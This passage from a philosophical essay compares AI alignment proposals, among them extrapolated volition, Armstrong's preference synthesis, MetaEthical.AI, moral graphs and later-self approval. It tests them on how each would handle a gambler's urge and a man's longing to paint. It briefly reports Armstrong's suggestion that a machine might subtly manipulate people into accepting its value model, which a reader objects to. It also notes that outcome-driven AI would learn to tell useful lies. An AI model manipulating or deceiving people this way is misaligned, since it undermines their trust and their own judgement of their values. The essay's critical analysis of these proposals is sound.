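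Knowing more and thinking faster would help Mara no more than full information did. The clause that bears on her case is "more the people we wished we were", which Yudkowsky illustrates with Fred's decision to kill Steve. Fred says that Steve hurts people and needs to be stopped, but the machine examines Fred's mind and finds that this is a rationalisation of his hatred. It also finds that Fred believes hatred is never an appropriate reason to kill, and that he hopes to become a celestial being of pure energy who hates nobody. It predicts that his wish to be free of hatred will deepen over the years, even after he learns that there are no such beings. It then works out that if he hated Steve less, he would be horrified at his earlier self. Yudkowsky concludes that Fred's volition does not include killing Steve.

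The machine discredits Fred's desire in the strict sense, since it leaves the desire out instead of outweighing it. Yudkowsky's general principle is that a person's volition should take into account only the desires she would want included. The machine would therefore check whether Mara wanted her urge to bet included before working out what she wanted overall.

Watson's objection applies here too, because a wish about which desires to include is itself a desire. The method also favours that wish from the start. The machine weakened Fred's hatred and found that he would be horrified by the murder, but it could have weakened his scruples instead and found that he would be embarrassed at having hesitated. Yudkowsky needs a reason to weaken the hatred and not the scruples. His story contains one, since Fred believes that hatred is never an appropriate reason to kill, but that belief is a judgement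 about reasons, and Watson thought that such judgements were what gave some desires authority over others.

Tomas also wants to be the sort of person who does not long to paint. If the machine modelled him after the longing had faded, it might well predict that he would be relieved, and it would then leave the longing out of his extrapolated values. It would keep the longing only if it predicted that his wish to be rid of it would fade as he learned more and thought for longer.

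Yudkowsky suggested three rough measures of how far to trust an extrapolation. *Spread* is how unpredictable the result is. *Muddle* is how far a person contradicts himself, like someone who would not want a banana if he got one but would complain if he didn't get one. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as he is now. Tomas is muddled, since he is ashamed when he paints and longs to paint when he doesn't. Yudkowsky acknowledged that extrapolating someone's wish to be better could increase or reduce the spread. Armstrong argued in the forum post *CEV* that including this wish would make different people's volitions diverge, because their ideals differ widely when they think in distant, abstract terms.

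Yudkowsky wanted the machine to be much more willing to prevent things than to bring them about when acting on a distant or muddled volition. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that people's remote future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody alive can understand. That may not justify filling people's lives with cheesecake now, but it probably justifies stopping anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes. By the same reasoning, a cautious machine would erase neither Tomas's longing nor Mara's urge. If the muddle and spread were too great, it would leave the question open and call a programmer.

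### A method of finding out

Luke Muehlhauser and Chris Williamson compared extrapolated volition with ideal-adviser theories such as Railton's in their LessWrong post on Sobel's objections and the parliament of possible selves. The two have similar structures and so face similar objections. But an ideal-adviser theory is supposed to define what is good for someone, so it has to give a plausible answer in every case. Extrapolation is only supposed to help a machine find out what is good for that person, accurately enough to be useful. No member of the parliament could compare its own life with every other, which might rule out using the parliament to define a person's good but still allow a useful estimate of it.

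This is a fair defence against errors of detail, but it helps less with Mara's case. The parliament's vote is supposed to estimate whether her urge has authority, and it can't be more or less accurate unless some fact already determines that.

Yudkowsky replied to the post that a version of him addicted to heroin would think heroin a great idea, but that he did not want this to count as a reason to give him any. He thought the machine should model how his current values would judge possible experiences, rather than simply adopt the impulses of the selves he might become. This gives Mara a reason to ignore whatever she would want after a year immersed in betting. However, her current attitudes include the urge, and the machine would still have to work out which of those attitudes were values.

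Extrapolated volition has since become more a distant ideal than a design. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later statement of the idea, recommends against giving this goal to the first very capable AI. It proposes that this AI perform limited tasks, and that the people involved might agree in advance to try extrapolation with the second. The page also includes greater self-control among the improvements that the machine should model. As it concedes, this raises the question of "which parts of the self normatively get to control which other parts", which Mara needs answered.

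Arbital gives more modest advice about people whose preferences conflict. Suppose someone prefers onions to pineapple on her pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. A helpful friend could offer her all three at once, give her the one she would enjoy most, or let her choose and only make sure the pizza isn't poisoned. Any of these would do for pizza. But letting Mara choose at nine in the evening would mean letting her bet, and her urge conflicts with her own view of whether betting is a harmless choice, like a topping, or a harm to prevent, like poison.

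### Armstrong's synthesis of partial preferences

Stuart Armstrong, who proved with Sören Mindermann that behaviour alone cannot reveal a person's goals, concluded that a machine would have to look for those goals in her thinking. In a 2019 research agenda, he proposed combining the many small preferences someone has at a given time into one utility function, which assigns a number to every possible world. He called this synthesising the function rather than discovering it, because he saw no good reason to think that a uniquely correct one existed.

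The raw material is what Armstrong called *partial preferences*. A person has one when she compares two situations in her own mental model that differ in a single respect, as when someone thinks "I wish I was rich". Mara has one when she pictures tonight with a bet and without, and finds the bet more exciting. Armstrong openly treats it as an assumption, which no fact forces on anyone, that such comparisons are a person's preferences. The machine would then proceed roughly as follows:

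1. It identifies her partial preferences and how intensely she holds each one. These include preferences she would form if someone asked her a short question. Longer questions might talk her into preferences she didn't have.
2. It groups similar preferences together and extends them to situations she has never considered.
3. It puts them on a common scale.
4. It uses her *meta-preferences*, meaning her preferences about her own preferences, to raise or lower the weights of the others.
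5. It adds up the results. If she also has preferences about the synthesis itself, such as wanting her values to be simple, these can change how it carries out the other steps.

In this scheme, one desire can discredit another. Suppose Mara's urge to bet has a weight of 10 and her concern for her savings and sleep has a weight of 6. On these weights alone, betting is the preferred option. If her wish to be rid of the urge is strong enough to halve its weight, the urge counts for only 5 and her concern for her savings and sleep outweighs it. The urge still counts for 5 when someone offers her a free bet, so the wish reduces its weight even when nothing competes with it.

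The size of the reduction depends on how strongly Mara holds the wish. Armstrong says that a vague meta-preference need not override a strong love for a particular person, which seems sensible. But if Mara's urge doubled in strength while her wish stayed the same, the urge would return to 10 and prevail. Armstrong gives desires about desires a special role because he considers them a crucial feature of human beings, but he does not try to answer Watson's question about why they should have one. He admits that several of his choices are somewhat arbitrary. He was aiming for an adequate result and doubted that there was a best one.

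Tomas's wish would reduce the weight of his longing to paint in the same way. The synthesis would correct the wish if the wish rested on a factual mistake. For example, if someone wants to date a particular man only because she thinks she would then be happy and respected, the synthesis keeps her desires for happiness and respect and drops her desire to date him. But Armstrong accepted that a bigoted or selfish person would end up with a bigoted or selfish utility function. When a critic complained that many people have terrible meta-preferences, he replied that in those cases he would give more weight to the preferences themselves. Tomas's longing could then keep its weight, but someone other than Tomas would have to decide that his wish was a terrible meta-preference.

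Armstrong also gave special treatment to preferences about what sort of person to be. He suggested combining them so that the total stays close to the worst-satisfied one, which means a surplus of one part of a person's identity can't make up for the loss of another. He was reluctant to reduce such a preference to zero even if the person disowned it. If Tomas longs to *be* a painter, part of his longing would survive. The same rule would protect any preference Mara has for being someone who takes risks.

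The result would also depend on when the machine looked. Armstrong noted that a short window gives too much influence to momentary urges, and that a long one leaves more room for manipulation and drift. People also tend to say no when a machine tells them what they really want. Armstrong thought it might help to involve them in the construction, and even suggested that a machine might subtly manipulate someone towards accepting the result if its designers were confident it was safe. One reader objected that people who found out would trust the machine less. Manipulation would also make their acceptance worthless as evidence that the machine had got their values right.

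The agenda left much of the work to future methods, and Armstrong agreed with a critic that the machine learning of the time could not do it. But a paper he co-wrote in 2022 carried his emphasis on meta-preferences into the newer proposals discussed below.

### MetaEthical.AI

June Ku wanted a theory precise enough for a computer to follow and wrote it as a program. *Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment*, Ku's 2019 introduction to the project, assumes that the machine has unlimited computing power and a complete causal model of the world and of the adult human brains in it.

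The machine first works out what computation a brain performs by looking for a decision algorithm (a set of beliefs, preferences and rules for acting on them) that matches the brain's physical processes. To match, letting the brain run for a moment and then translating its state into the algorithm's terms must always give the same result as translating first and then running the algorithm. Among the algorithms that pass, *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley* favours those that summarise the brain's workings compactly, explain as much as possible, and portray the person as coherent and good at choosing means to her ends.

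Part of the algorithm concerns what to do. Another part contains standards for what to value or how to decide, which Ku calls higher-order decision criteria. The machine simulates every way the person might develop from now on and combines the values of all these future selves. A future self gets more weight if its values changed in ways that satisfied the person's own criteria, if it is more likely to come about, and if other influences have not distorted it. Ku defines a distortion as any change in values that the criteria don't govern, and expects most distortions to come from noise, bias and mere association.

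Suppose Mara tends to give up an attitude when she notices that it survives only because she avoids thinking about the next day. The machine would give a lot of weight to a future Mara who lost her urge by applying this standard. It would give little to one whose resolve gave way after months of free drinks at a casino, because her standards did not bring about the change. The machine could use this test to choose between a year of argument and a year of immersion, each of which would produce a self who endorsed it. But if Mara's standards ranked vivid experience above argument, the machine would favour immersion, and if they did not clearly rank either above the other, it would have no basis for choosing.

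A reader asked how to tell a distortion from a taste, since much of what makes people unique is what others might call their distortions. Ku could only repeat the definition, but added that a higher-order criterion doesn't count as a distortion just because it loses to another, and is more like a reason that other reasons override. This seems reasonable. Once we know Mara's standards, we can say which changes they governed, but the answer then depends entirely on why those standards have authority.

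Ku's theory comes closer than Frankfurt's to meeting Watson's objection, because it gives no special status to desires merely for being about other desires. In the discussion of the 2021 talk *25 min talk on metaethical ai with questions from stuart*, Ku explains that people's conscious desires matter little unless they meet the standards people implicitly use when they reflect. Mara's wish to be rid of her urge would have to meet these standards, like anything else she wants. The standards also have a different role from her desires, since she uses them to settle conflicts between those desires. However, Ku concedes that we can judge one such standard rational only by relying on others. Someone who asked why Mara should follow the standards her brain happens to contain would learn only that she does use them when she reflects.

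The theory could help Tomas if his wish fails one of his own standards. Perhaps he gives up attitudes when he finds that he holds them out of fear. In that case the future selves with the most weight would probably be glad of his longing. But his upbringing may have shaped his standards as well as his wish, so that he judges every activity by whether it pays. Ku's definition of distortion does not help here, because it applies to changes after the machine begins its simulation, and whatever Tomas's parents did to him is already part of the brain the machine starts from.

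Ku contrasted this approach with a 2012 proposal by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, which would simulate an entire person thinking for a very long time. Ku worried that the simulated person might keep his moral blind spots, go subtly mad or gradually turn into someone else, and thought it cleaner to extrapolate only his reasoning about values. But Ku had tried to extract the criteria on their own and found the brain too messy for that. MetaEthical.AI therefore also simulates whole people, and relies on the weights to separate reasoning from everything else.

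The project produced a specification, not a working system. When Ku introduced it, about 42 per cent of the program's procedures had automated tests. These were mostly the easier ones, because code written for an infinitely powerful computer is hard to test on a real one.

### Values together with their reasons

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues question the starting point of such projects. They argue that preferences are not basic, because people construct them from their values, social norms and what they take to be reasons, and that a ranking of options leaves most of this out. They also deny that rational people must have a complete ranking, since some values may have no common measure. They think an AI should follow standards suited to its social role, such as that of an assistant, and that the people it affects should negotiate those standards.

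This changes what information a machine needs about Mara. People might agree, for instance, that an assistant should not help anyone undo a lock they set for themselves earlier the same day. The assistant could follow this rule without determining which of Mara's desires had authority. But the rule would also require it to keep Tomas away from an art shop if he had asked it to that morning. In *Position*, Kazeev and Phan (2026) raise the related worry that people with bad values may negotiate bad standards.

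Other researchers have tried to collect people's values along with the reasons behind them. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024), Oliver Klingefjord, Ryan Lowe and Joe Edelman had a chatbot interview people about how an AI should respond to difficult requests, such as one for advice about abortion. The chatbot helped each person identify the value behind their opinion, expressed as a list of things to pay attention to when choosing. Participants then read about someone who had moved from one value to another, and said whether she had become wiser. Their answers formed a *moral graph*, in which arrows lead from each value to those that people consider wiser in a given situation.

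The researchers tested the method on 500 Americans with three deliberately divisive requests. About 89 per cent of participants felt well represented by the process, and about as many thought the final graph was fair even if their own value was not judged the wisest. These results are encouraging for a method of settling public disagreements, but they measure satisfaction with the process, not whether the highest-ranked values really were wiser.

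A moral graph partly answers Watson, because it compares values by whether people judge a change from one to another to be an improvement. It doesn't assume that a desire has authority because it is about another desire. One arrow might lead from "spend time only on what pays" to "make room for things worth doing in themselves", which would favour Tomas's longing. But the arrows come from other people's judgements, and Newman, Bloom and Knobe found that people tend to see their own values in someone else's true self. Participants who thought painting frivolous might draw the arrow the other way, and so might Tomas if he drew his own graph.

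*Full-Stack Alignment* (2025), by Zhi-Xuan, Edelman and many others, extends this approach from AI systems to the institutions that use them. It calls for "thick" models of value, which record enough about norms and reasons to distinguish a lasting value from a passing preference. Such a model would show that Mara's wish depends on concern for her sister, and perhaps that Tomas's depends on fear. Someone would still have to judge that concern for a sister is a good reason for such a wish and fear is not.

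### Approval by the later self

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, complain that *Full-Stack Alignment* describes what coherent values should look like without providing a mechanism for training or controlling an AI. They also think most earlier work treats preferences as fixed, although the systems people use every day help shape what they want. They therefore propose having an AI use a person's behaviour, feedback and language to estimate how her preferences and beliefs change as she interacts with it, and limiting the changes it may cause.

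One limit concerns conflict between the layers of a person's preferences, from momentary urges to lasting values. Another is approval by her later self:

*D*(τ; θ*_T*) ≤ ε

Here τ is everything that happens up to time *T*, including how her preferences change, and θ*_T* is what she prefers at the end. *D* measures how dissatisfied she then is with the way things went, and ε is the most dissatisfaction the designers will allow.

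An assistant would meet this condition if it helped Mara keep her blocker for a year and she was glad of it afterwards. It would also meet it if it turned her into a contented gambler who thought her old worries were silly. Both outcomes would reduce the conflict between her preferences, so the limit on conflict can't distinguish them either. Kanwal and Tran add a limit on influence, which restricts how far and how fast the AI may move her preferences from what they would have been under some baseline, such as minimal intervention. This would stop an assistant from quickly making her a happier gambler, but it could also stop one from helping her quit gambling. They acknowledge this difficulty and note that a baseline of not intervening is inadequate for people whose existing preferences involve addiction.

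Tomas might be content once his longing had gone, so his later self could approve of losing it. His twenty years of habit suggest that he would go on avoiding galleries without an assistant's influence, so an assistant that revived his interest in painting would risk exceeding its limit on influence. Another of the proposal's conditions protects him better. It requires an AI that is uncertain about someone's preferences to keep that person's options open, which would make it reluctant to help Tomas get rid of the longing permanently.

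Kanwal and Tran call these conditions meta-preferences, but the conditions are the designers' preferences about how an AI may change people, and Mara might not share them. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that the conditions are "not uniquely correct" and that people have to decide which changes in a person count as improvements.

Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, argues that appealing to meta-preferences cannot avoid this problem. People disagree about how to resolve conflicts between values just as they disagree about the values, and there is no neutral position from which to judge. Designers therefore face the regress that Watson found in Frankfurt's hierarchy of desires, and can end it only with an arbitrary choice. The argument also counts against Armstrong's synthesis.

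The argument shows that designers can't present their meta-preferences as neutral. But a choice without a neutral justification may not always be arbitrary. Street would say that Mara can reasonably judge her urge by her other values, though someone with different values would judge it differently. This supports a choice Mara makes from her own outlook, not one a designer makes on her behalf.

Spizzirri would prefer a system whose understanding of values keeps developing as it interacts with people, and leaves open whether anyone can build one. Such a system could avoid making an early mistake permanent. But if Mara told it at nine in the evening that she had changed her mind about betting, it would have to decide whether she was correcting it or having a lapse.

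### A floor that no volition overrides

Kazeev and Phan object that Yudkowsky's proposal is "volitional all the way down", since its only standard of correctness is what humanity would want, and nobody can apply that standard without solving the whole problem of extrapolation. They propose instead that an AI should aim to be competent, meaning that it solves people's actual problems, and should do so only in ways that are accurate, honest and lawful. People may disagree about much else, and an AI can adapt to them, but no preference, actual or extrapolated, overrides these requirements.

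Under the floor, an assistant could not flatter Mara about her chances of winning back her losses, however much she enjoyed hearing it, or invent a story about a bankrupt gambler to keep her from betting. Kazeev and Phan point out that an AI that aimed only at good outcomes would learn to tell people useful lies, so they treat honesty as a limit on what it may do, not as one benefit to weigh against others.

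Critics may object that the floor is a product of Western thought since the Enlightenment. Kazeev and Phan grant that their defence of it belongs to a tradition, but reply that each part is judged against something other than a population's preferences. For example, accuracy is judged against the facts, and honesty against what the system itself represents as true. This reply is convincing for accuracy, but competence is a harder case because someone has to choose which outcome to measure. Kazeev and Phan leave that choice to the user's goals, and regard conflicts between goals as legitimate trade-offs where the floor is not at stake.

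Neither legal betting within Mara's means nor painting violates any part of the floor. Kazeev and Phan say that AI should serve the values people aspire to, not the preferences they reveal in the moment, so an assistant following them would support Mara's wish. But Tomas aspires to be a man who does not care about painting. An honest assistant could tell him what evening classes cost and correct any false beliefs he has about painters' lives. If he then asked for help in getting rid of the longing, the assistant could not use the floor to decide whether to agree.
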